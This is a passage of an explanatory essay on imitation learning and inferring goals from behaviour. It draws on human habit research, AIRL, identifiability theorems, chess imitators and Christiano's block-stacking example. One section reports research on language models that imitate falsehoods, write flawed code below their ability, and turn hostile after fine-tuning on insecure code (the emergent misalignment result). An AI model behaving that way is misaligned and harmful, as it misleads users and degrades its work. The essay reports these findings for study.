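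Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the contingency instead. Over three days, people pressed keys for points, with ΔP (the probability of earning points after a press minus the probability without one) at 0.6. They practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6. Then ΔP dropped to −0.3, so people earned more by not pressing. In the first experiment, the rate of the overtrained response fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second, and that of the less practised response from 0.88 to 0.36. None of the three experiments found an effect of overtraining.

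Some people keep responding for a reward after it has lost its value, but this doesn't prove that they are acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people who are full may still want to earn snacks for later, or may press keys out of boredom. They replaced snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour. The other 36 adjusted less and rated the devalued reward as more pleasant, which suggests that some had not understood that it now cost them money. Three days of training produced no more persistence than one day.

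People do have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to answer quickly, but gave the right one when they had time to prepare. So the same person can act from habit or for a goal, depending on the conditions. For imitation learning, this is evidence against the idea that a human expert's routines are mostly carried out without regard to a goal. If people usually revise a practised action when they have time to think, a copy that repeats the action at a fixed frequency leaves out more of the expert than the word "habit" suggests.

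### What children take from a demonstration

Developmental psychologists have also studied what children copy when they imitate. In 1995 Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to carry out simple acts, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. The children had never seen the toy come apart, yet they pulled it apart about as often as children who had watched the adult succeed. A system that matched the adult's occupancy measure would have learned to reproduce the failed attempts. Children who watched a mechanical device make the movements pulled the toy apart much less often.

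Meltzoff concluded that the children had understood what the adult was trying to do. Huang, Heyes and Charman questioned this in 2002, after finding that infants also completed such acts when a demonstration only drew attention to the relevant parts of the toy. The children might have worked out what the toy could do without thinking about the adult's aims.

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported that 14-month-olds copy selectively. The infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders, only 21% did. The rest seemed to understand that she had used her head because her hands were occupied. In 2012, Beisert and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that the blanket distracted the infants. They reported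 that the difference disappeared once infants had time to get used to the blanket.

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found in 2005 that children can copy more than they need to. They showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included poking the stick into a hole at the top, which achieved nothing. With an opaque box, both species copied the useless step. With a transparent box, where they could see that the step did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it but the children still copied it.

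The children may still have understood the goal. Lyons, Young and Keil argued in 2007 that children take an adult's deliberate steps to be causally necessary, and other psychologists think children want to do things the way the adult does. The chimpanzees may have cared only about the reward and used the demonstration to learn how the box worked. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, built a similar learner. It observes the effects of a mentor's actions and uses what it learns to pursue its own reward, without copying the actions or assuming that the mentor shares its goals.

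### Roadworks on road A

If roadworks double the time on road A to 20 minutes, a copy that keeps choosing routes at the old frequencies averages 0.799 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.001 × 6 ≈ 19.0 minutes. Someone who wants a quick, lawful delivery switches to road B and takes 15 minutes.

Retraining the copy with GAIL on the old record would only reproduce the same frequencies, because the comparison doesn't include travel times. The costs of 0, 1.39 and 6.68 recovered earlier for the three roads have the same defect, because they are attached to the roads themselves and don't change when the travel times do.

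Whether the copy has failed depends on how the driver would respond. If the driver takes road A out of habit and would sit in the roadworks for a week before thinking of B, the copy stays accurate for that week. If the driver would switch at once, the total variation distance between copy and driver rises overnight from 0 to 0.8. A fair test therefore compares how the copy and the expert respond to the same change.

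### Rewards that survive a change in the environment

A learned reward could do better, if it rewards the right things. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state, does not change which policy is best. The added terms cancel along a path, much as they did in ValueDICE.

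This harmless addition can do damage in a new environment. In a maze where the path to the target goes around the left of a wall, a learned reward may give credit for stepping left because that brings the agent closer. If someone moves the wall so that only the path on the right is open, the reward still gives credit for stepping left, which now leads to a dead end.

Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator as GAIL does, but fixes the discriminator's form:

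D(s, a, s′) = e^(f(s, a, s′)) / (e^(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

Here D estimates the probability that a step came from the expert. When the copy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can equal ½ only if e^f = π_E(a | s), so f = ln π_E(a | s) survives as a usable reward. For the driver this is the list of road costs with the sign reversed, and it would transfer no better. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

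f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the expert is soft-optimal, the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, then ln π_E(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s onwards, including the entropy bonus. Setting the two expressions equal for every possible step gives h = V and g = r, each up to a constant. So g represents the expert's goal, separated from the effects of the environment's layout, which are included in h. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

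Applying this to the driver means replacing the single state "depot" with a state for each minute on each road. Suppose every minute of driving carries the same penalty and being in the square carries an extra one. Without discounting, the old frequencies then imply a penalty of 0.277 per minute, and a penalty for the square equal to about 28 minutes of driving. The table shows what a soft-optimal driver with those penalties would do during the roadworks.

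| System | Road A | Road B | Square | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old frequencies | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 19.0 |
| Soft-optimal for the inferred costs | 19.9% | 79.7% | 0.4% | 16.0 |
| Quick, lawful delivery | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15.0 |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.0 |

Using the inferred costs saves three of the four minutes that the copy wastes, but the van also crosses the square four times as often as before, because the alternatives have become slower. The inferred costs also depend on a guess that the driver avoids B to save time and takes it only by chance. The next section discusses whether engineers should make such assumptions about an expert's rationality.

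Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by changing the environment after training. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the target after they moved the wall. In a second task, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy carried over | −58.8 |
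| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The ant trained with AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. The GAIL ant did not move forwards at all. GAIL had scored slightly higher in the ordinary test with four working legs, 1,359 to AIRL's 1,239, so that test did not reveal the difference.

The comparison is not quite even, because AIRL's policy was retrained on the disabled ant and GAIL's was not. But retraining alone does not explain the gap, since other methods that retrained with a learned reward also failed to move the ant forwards. Restricting the reward to states can also make ordinary imitation worse, which is a more serious limitation. On the Half-Cheetah running task, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert.

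These results are from 2017, and later work has relied on them heavily. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the same transfer tasks, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the condition that the true reward must depend on the state alone. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still cites Fu and colleagues for the claim that AIRL's reward generalizes better than GAIL's. It adds that AIRL is less sensitive to suboptimal demonstrations. The transfer tests could not have shown this, because their experts were policies trained on the true reward, without a human expert's old habits or biases.

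### How varied would the record have to be?

A defender of copying can object that all these tests use situations the copy has never seen. If the record covered mornings with roadworks, school holidays and a talking satnav, and listed these conditions as part of the state, the copy would learn to switch roads when the driver does. With enough variety in the record, it would pass every test a psychologist could devise, and the distinction between copying behaviour and capturing goals would disappear.

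The objection is right in principle. If the copy matches the expert's occupancy measure over a state that includes every relevant condition, it also matches the expert's response to each condition. Within that range, nobody could tell the copy's habits from the expert's goals by watching. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how many conditions there are and how the copy generalises between them.

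Ten conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Estimating a frequency of about 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 mornings, or one working year. A copy that had to learn each combination separately would therefore need roughly a thousand years of driving. If each condition shifts the driver's odds by a fixed factor regardless of the others, the choice between A and B requires estimating only eleven numbers, and a few years might be enough. But this is an assumption about the driver, and the record can't guarantee that it holds for combinations missing from the record.

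A correct model of the driver's goals needs less variety, though it still needs some. Ignoring the square, one driver might assign a penalty of 0.277 to each minute and none to passing the school, while another might assign 0.5 to each minute and 1.115 to passing the school. Both would choose road B on 20% of ordinary mornings, but during the roadworks the first would take road A on 20% of mornings and the second on only 3%. If the model has the right form, data from both kinds of morning determine the two penalties, and the engineer can then predict the driver's choices for travel times that have never occurred. AIRL would face the same ambiguity on the original record. Its proof doesn't apply there because it requires the expert's possible moves to link all the states, and a van already on road A can only carry on.

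The conditions also have to vary separately. If roadworks only ever took place in the school holidays, the record could not show which of them made the driver change roads. If a condition occurs on one morning in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 mornings, or twelve working years, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The driver must also have known about the change, because a morning when the roadworks came as a surprise can't show how the driver would respond to roadworks known in advance.

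Variety is hardest to obtain when the change happens inside the expert. A driver whose own child starts at the school may begin to avoid it, though the roads and timetables have not changed. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, discuss this problem for experts whose intentions shift during a task, such as people clearing a table who may start with the red, green or blue block. They note that different models of an expert's intent can produce the same occupancy measure over states and actions. They therefore include the intent in the occupancy measure and infer it from the demonstrations and, where possible, from a few that someone has labelled. The method requires a finite list of possible intents in advance, and an engineer who had never thought of the school would have left it out.

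## What is gained and lost by assuming nothing about rationality

Seo and Unhelkar's method works only if somebody lists the possible intents beforehand. Every method of inferring a goal needs some such help, because behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they act on it, and both are unknown. A driver who takes road B instead of road A one morning in five may want to use B sometimes, or may want to use A every day and sometimes be careless. An engineer who makes an assumption about one unknown can infer the other. Distribution matching makes no assumption about either, so it cannot make a wrong one, but the copy also reproduces whatever the expert did badly.

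### The Boltzmann model and the driver

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three assumptions that engineers use most. The expert may be optimal, may maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness (the soft-optimal expert of Ho and Ermon), or may be Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing actions with probability

P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and β measures how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The driver's choice of road doesn't affect later mornings, so the reward for the trip can replace Q*, and the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models coincide.

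Suppose that only time separates road A from road B, and that each minute costs one unit of reward. The record then fixes β:

P(A)/P(B) = e^(β(15 − 10)) = 0.799/0.2, so β = ln(3.995)/5 ≈ 0.277 per minute

If time were all that mattered on the third road as well, the driver would cross the pedestrian square on 71% of mornings, because it is the fastest route. The actual figure is 0.1%, so the driver must have something against the square. Call this aversion x, measured in minutes of driving:

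P(A)/P(C) = e^(β(6 + x − 10)) = 799, so x = 4 + ln(799)/0.277 ≈ 28 minutes

This is where the 28-minute penalty in the roadworks example came from. Copying doesn't produce such a figure, which an engineer can use to predict what the driver would do if the travel times changed.

Both figures depend on the assumption that A and B differ only in time. The previous section described another driver with the same record, who cares more about time (0.5 per minute) and also dislikes passing the school. For that driver, the aversion to the square comes to about 20 minutes. And if the trips on B are a habit left over from an old road closure, β does not measure the driver's attitude to time.

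The record does not even determine the sign of the reward. Suppose the driver enjoys every minute on the road, would enjoy crossing the square as much as 28 extra minutes of driving, and has a β of −0.277, which makes the driver more likely to choose worse actions. The two sign changes, in the reward and in β, cancel, so every probability stays the same.

| Inferred driver | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | A system maximizing this reward |
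|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes driving and the square, β = 0.277 | −10 | −15 | −34 | takes A every morning |
| Likes driving and the square, β = −0.277 | 10 | 15 | 34 | crosses the square every morning |

The record fits both drivers equally well. Nobody would believe in the second one, but that is because of a prior belief about people.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner, p, as whatever turns a person's reward function, R, into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

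More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The theorem also applies to the experiments in the previous section. When a rat stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike, psychologists conclude that it had been pressing for the food. But its behaviour would also fit a planner that always acts against the rat's preferences, if the rat hated the food while it was pressing and came to like it afterwards. Psychologists rule this out because they assume that animals broadly pursue what they want.

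The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a hypothesis, and found that three absurd pairs come out close to the shortest possible. Applied to the driver, they are:

- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The driver wants to do exactly what the driver does, and succeeds.
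- The driver wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always fails.

Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than a program for the policy. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so its program is close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra lines, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between a plausible reward and its opposite.

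These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible account of a human being is much longer, but this has weaker support, and they call it a conjecture. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product and each person. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple theory of it.

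They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Goal inference is therefore still possible, but only for someone willing to supply them. The result also weakens the common criticism that distribution matching does not reveal the expert's goals, since no method that uses only the expert's behaviour does.

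### How wrong can the assumption be?

An engineer's assumption about rationality may be roughly right. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Identifies the right best policies when | Ranks all policies correctly when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the assumption is exactly right | never |
| Boltzmann | the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only the size of β is wrong |
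| Soft-optimal | the errors meet a condition with no simple description | only the weight on randomness is wrong |

An engineer who sets β to 1 instead of 0.277 still ranks the driver's options correctly, because only the units of reward change. The proof applies only when β is positive, so it does not rule out errors from a reversed sign.

The condition for the Boltzmann model is easy to meet, but it fails when the expert's most frequent action is a mistake. A driver might want to avoid the school every morning but forget on four mornings out of five. The Boltzmann model would conclude that this driver prefers road A, and a system maximizing the inferred reward would pass the school every day. A copy of the driver would still take road B on 200 mornings in 1,000. The rationality assumption does worse than copying here because it treats a frequent mistake as a goal.

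When actions have lasting effects, the engineer must also know how heavily the expert discounts the future and how the environment responds to each action. In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in either removes the guarantee of finding the best policy, though they thought a small error would do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach about 0.5.

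The cause is the addition γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the discussion of AIRL, which changes the reward without changing the best policy. It cancels along a path only if γ equals the expert's discount factor. If the engineer uses 0.99 and the expert's factor is 0.98, each step leaves an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′). Φ can be any size, and if it is 10,000 in one state, the agent receives a false bonus of about 100 every time it arrives there. This does not arise in the driver's problem, because the choice of road does not affect the next morning.

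Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. Such a reversal is often less serious than it sounds. A driver who takes A on 50.1% of mornings and B on 49.9% has the opposite preference to a driver with those figures swapped, and nobody could tell the two apart from an ordinary record. But neither driver cares much which road to take. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so the reversal is scored as the worst possible error. When a driver takes A on 79.9% of mornings and B on 20%, a long record leaves no doubt about which is more frequent.

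All these theorems are about what can be guaranteed when almost any reward is possible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that narrowing the set of candidate rewards may remove the bad cases, provided the set still includes the true reward. They add that weaker guarantees may be possible under other distance measures.

Another option is to improve the model of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for people's inconsistent discounting of the future and their attitudes to risk. In one experimental comparison, wrong models of the expert produced large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Others have tried to learn people's biases from data, with considerable practical difficulty. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.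 An engineer who only wants to copy the expert can ignore most of these problems because, as they also note, a reward used only for imitation need not match the expert's intentions.

### Does GAIL assume that the expert is rational?

GAIL's derivation starts from a soft-optimal expert, but whether this rationality assumption has any effect depends on which cost functions the engineer allows.

If any cost function is allowed, no pattern of choices could contradict the assumption that the driver is soft-optimal, so the engineer learns nothing about the driver by making it. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The method used to find the driver's road costs works for any three positive frequencies, whether they came from a careful professional or from someone rolling dice.

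The driver's record refutes the assumption that only time matters. Adding a penalty for the square restores the fit, but a model with two adjustable numbers will fit any three frequencies in which A and B differ. The model becomes testable only when conditions change, as in the roadworks example, where the driver's choices could contradict its predictions. A rationality assumption limits what behaviour a model can explain when it requires the same costs to explain behaviour in more than one situation. GAIL in its ideal form never requires this, because it can set a separate cost for every pair of state and action.

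What remains is the engineer's judgment that the expert's behaviour is worth reproducing. This too is a normative assumption, and no algorithm checks it.

### The argument that matching copies mistakes

If the expert's behaviour contains errors, the critics argue, the copy will contain them too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent version of the argument. They write that an imitator which makes no allowance for a poor expert will repeat the expert's mistakes, and that without a reward or other corrective signal nothing pushes it to improve. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

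1. The training objective never mentions success.
2. An exact match reproduces every frequency in the expert's behaviour.
3. Some of those frequencies are frequencies of mistakes.
4. So an exact match makes the expert's mistakes as often as the expert does.

The objectives of GAIL, ValueDICE and RED do not include success, but success can still affect whose behaviour is recorded. A delivery firm records drivers it has chosen to keep, and a hospital would record its better surgeons. This selection excludes the worst performers, but the data still contain the mistakes that good ones make.

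The claim about frequencies is true by definition, but it covers only the circumstances that the engineer recorded. Suppose the driver misses the turning for road A every Monday, after a late Sunday shift. If the record omits the day of the week, the copy makes the same number of detours on random days, wasting just as much time. A deliberate choice loses more when it is copied this way, as in the example of the outdoor events at the school. When the record leaves out the circumstances, the copy therefore keeps all the harm of a lapse but loses much of the benefit of good judgment. Critics could emphasise this more than they do.

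Most human experts certainly make some mistakes, and a system that matches how often an expert takes each action will reproduce them. But nobody can identify the mistakes without some idea of the expert's goals. The copying of mistakes is also an incomplete argument for inferring goals instead, because a system that infers goals must still separate mistakes from choices, and it can do so only by assuming something about the expert's rationality.

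### Chess programs that learn to blunder

Chess programs far stronger than any person can grade each move, so researchers can measure copied mistakes directly. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a neural network called Maia to predict a human player's next move. They took its design from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million online games between players in one rating band. The bands run from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525.

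Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, can go from random moves to superhuman strength with twelve million games of self-play. Maia was trained on as many human games and learned to play like amateurs. This is what we would expect if the training objective, rather than a shortage of data, keeps an imitator near the level of those it copies.

The test used about 500,000 positions for each rating band. The comparison programs were Leela and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine limited to various search depths.

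| Program | Human moves correctly predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 33% to 41% |
| Leela | 46% at best |
| Maia | 46% to 53% |

Each version of Maia was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level of the players whose games it had learned from. Weakening Stockfish did not make it play more like a weak player. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, so weakening it introduced errors that differed from human ones.

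Maia also predicted large human errors better than Leela did, but all the programs were less accurate when the human move was worse, so Maia copied good moves better than bad ones. It plays the move it assigns the highest probability, which averages away some individual errors. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated around 1100 had a rating of 1487.

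Some of what Maia copied looks like human bias. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared its moves with Leela's and found that Maia favoured captures and checks more strongly and played fewer moves at the edges of the board. Maia did not share the human tendency to overlook backward moves. In the games studied, Maia and a stronger program played as a team, so some positions may have been unlike those in Maia's training data.

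Individual quirks are harder to capture, because there is less data about one person than about a whole rating band. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia on one player's games improved its predictions by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the original Maia was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games, because it starts from players who resemble the new one. Another program can identify a player with high accuracy from a set of games, so these quirks are consistent, whether or not they express preferences.

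The latest version, Maia-3, appears in *Chessformer* (2026). It learned from fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. *Chessformer* lists reproducing natural mistakes among its uses, and *Matilda* calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. But predictive accuracy is an imperfect test of the argument about frequencies because, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out, it ignores the natural variability of human play. A copy of the driver that always took A would predict 79.9% of mornings correctly, while a perfect copy, choosing at random with the driver's frequencies, would predict about 68%.

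### A copied blunder can have a different cause

A weak chess player may blunder because they didn't see a threat. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether a program that imitates weak players blunders for the same reason. They studied Maia-2, a network trained on 169 million games (*Maia-2*, 2024). It takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert.

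Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy varied with the rating setting by an average of only 0.57 percentage points per concept. The network's activity contained information about the threat even when its move did not respond to it.

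Next they retrained only the last layer, which turns this internal activity into a move and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in positions it had not trained on.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
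| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The improvement is large partly because of how Jiao and colleagues set up the test. They chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting, and used the best moves as the training targets. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage on other concepts. In a second experiment, they left the last layer unchanged and amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept. This raised accuracy at the lowest setting to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

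The results show that a program can copy a mistake without copying its cause, though they do not show what human beginners know. Maia-2 at a low setting makes a beginner's move even though it holds information that a beginner may lack. Matching people's moves is therefore not enough to understand why they err. If the purpose is to get better moves, however, the copied mistakes may be easier to remove than they look, as long as somebody supplies examples of good moves.

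### Falsehoods and flawed code in language models

Large language models also begin as imitators, because they are first trained to predict human text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful because they imitated their training text better.

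In the same year, OpenAI's researchers reported a similar effect in Codex, a model trained on public computer code. When the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs, Codex, like Maia-2, performed worse than it was able to, and the gap between its ability and its output grew with the size of the model. Training a model to continue documents encourages it to match their quality, even when that quality is poor.

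These figures are out of date because developers now also train their models with human ratings and automatic tests, so the finished assistants no longer learn only by imitation. But imitation can still spread a fault further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, the effect largely disappeared. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so what the model learned depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

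This counts against the idea that an imitator can only learn surface habits. A model that has learned from many human authors may use a demonstration to infer what kind of author would produce it. Nobody in this experiment asked the model to make that inference, and the inference can be wrong.

### Correcting the record

Engineers can respond to the argument about mistakes by improving the data. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis survey methods that filter out noisy demonstrations, rank demonstrations by quality, use hand-assigned confidence scores, or reduce an expert's influence during training when the demonstrations seem unreliable. Maia-2's rating input works similarly. Ratings depend on wins and losses, so they give the system information about success that its objective leaves out.

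For the driver, an engineer could delete the trips that look like mistakes and train a copy on the rest.

| Trips deleted | Road A | Road B | Square | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 11.0 |
| Trips across the square | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 11.0 |
| Trips on road B | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 10.0 |

Deleting the trip across the square is easy to justify because a written rule forbids it, so nobody needs to know what the driver was thinking. Deleting the trips on B saves a minute a day, but it is right only if those trips were mistakes. If the driver was keeping the van away from the school, the filter has removed the only evidence of that concern from the data. A system that inferred a dislike of driving time and optimized for it would also eliminate the trips on B, because it would treat them all as noise.

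This is the defenders' best reply, and it turns on the odds and the stakes. Let q be the probability that the trips on B are deliberate. If they are lapses, switching to A saves five minutes each time. If they are deliberate, switching does harm equal to g minutes, after allowing for the time saved. Switching is then worthwhile on average only if

5(1 − q) > gq

If g is also five minutes, the engineer should switch whenever lapses are more likely than not. If g is 45 minutes, switching is no better than leaving the trips alone once there is a 10% chance that the driver had a reason. Copying is therefore most attractive when the expert may have important unstated reasons, such as children's safety, and least attractive when errors are common and correcting them does no harm.

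The record contains neither q nor g. The engineer could ask the driver, which would usually take less work than any of the methods above. But asking also has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

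## What gets copied when an exact copy is impossible

A van can take any road the delivery driver takes, so an exact copy of the driver is possible. Many other imitators can't copy their expert exactly. They may have slower bodies than the expert, models too small to represent the expert's behaviour, or a poorer view of the situation. Such a system has to get some of the behaviour wrong, and the training method determines which parts.

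### A robot that stacks blocks too slowly

In *Against mimicry*, an article on the reference website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to take the 10 seconds. Yet Christiano observes that, by many natural standards, the robot would imitate the person best by failing every time.

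He gives no calculation, but one is easy to do. Each trial ends in a quick stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot fails in a share f of its trials, its probabilities are 0, 1 − f and f. The KL divergence with the robot first is then

KL(robot ‖ person) = (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/0) + f ln(f/0.05)

The first term is infinite if the robot ever stacks anything. At f = 1, the first term is zero and the second is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The table compares four robots and treats the two kinds of collapse as identical.

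| Measure | Never fails | Fails 5% | Fails 50% | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot ‖ person) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL(person ‖ robot) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

ValueDICE minimizes the divergence in the first row, so it would train the robot to fail. GAIL would too, because it minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which falls steadily as the failure rate rises. RED rewards whatever resembles the demonstrations, which include collapses but no slow stacks. Behavioural cloning corresponds to the second row, where every robot scores equally badly because none can produce a quick stack.

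Christiano claims that always failing makes the robot as hard as possible to tell from the person. This is true under GAIL's logarithmic score, but total variation is the same for every robot failure rate of 5% or more. At any of these rates, a discriminator that guesses which of the two produced a trial can be right at most 97.5% of the time.

The guarantee for every reward, which made close matching attractive earlier, also depends on total variation. It is therefore the same for a robot that stacks the blocks in 95% of trials as for one that never does.

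These figures compare whole trials, but the algorithms compare states and actions moment by moment. A slow robot moves the blocks through the same arrangements as the person, so if the engineer recorded the arrangements but not the speeds, its stacking might count as an excellent match.

### Choosing which differences matter

One reply to Christiano is to compare coarser features. If the engineer records only whether the blocks end up stacked, the person succeeds in 95% of trials and fails in 5%, and the robot can match those figures exactly by working slowly. Every divergence in the table is then zero at a failure rate of 5%, and always failing becomes the worst option. (The robot still knocks over one pile in twenty on purpose.)

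The drawback is that somebody has to choose the features. Ignoring time makes sense if the person is tidying a playroom. But if the blocks are on a conveyor belt that moves on after five seconds, a slow stack is as useless as a collapsed one. The record of the person's trials is the same in both cases, so preferring a slow success to a more faithful copy that fails assumes something about what the person was trying to do.

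An engineer who uses a different kind of distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, still has to make this choice. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between each pair of outcomes. Suppose the engineer decides that a quick stack is 1 unit from a slow stack and 10 units from a collapse. The robot that fails 5% of the time is then 0.95 units from the person, and the robot that always fails is 9.5 units away. If the engineer instead uses differences in duration, and a collapse takes 2 seconds, a quick stack is 7 units from a slow stack and only 1 from a collapse. The robot that always fails is then again the closer of the two, at 0.95 units compared with 6.65.

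Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests other ways to emphasise what matters, such as matching only the mean and variance of a person's answers, or adding together two scoring rules that reward different kinds of accuracy. It also warns that a system may act dangerously wherever it stops doing the task as a person would. One example is the copy that matched only the driver's average trip time and so began crossing the pedestrian square.

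Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, put the choice into a class of possible rewards. Their learner looks for the policy π, among those it can carry out, that minimizes

max_r [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ]

where J(π, r) is the return of π under the reward r, and r ranges over the class. The learner tries to fall as little as possible behind the expert under whichever reward makes it look worst. For a self-driving car, the class might contain rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and obeying speed limits. Their example of a good outcome is a humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball and learns a layup instead.

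Applied to the blocks, the formula gives three answers from one record:

| Rewards in the class | Best failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every bounded reward | anything from 5% to 100% |
| Any reward that depends only on whether the blocks are stacked | 5% |
| A reward for stacked blocks, and no other | 0% |

As the class of possible goals gets wider, the engineer has to assume less about the person's goal but also gets less guidance from the method about which failures to avoid.

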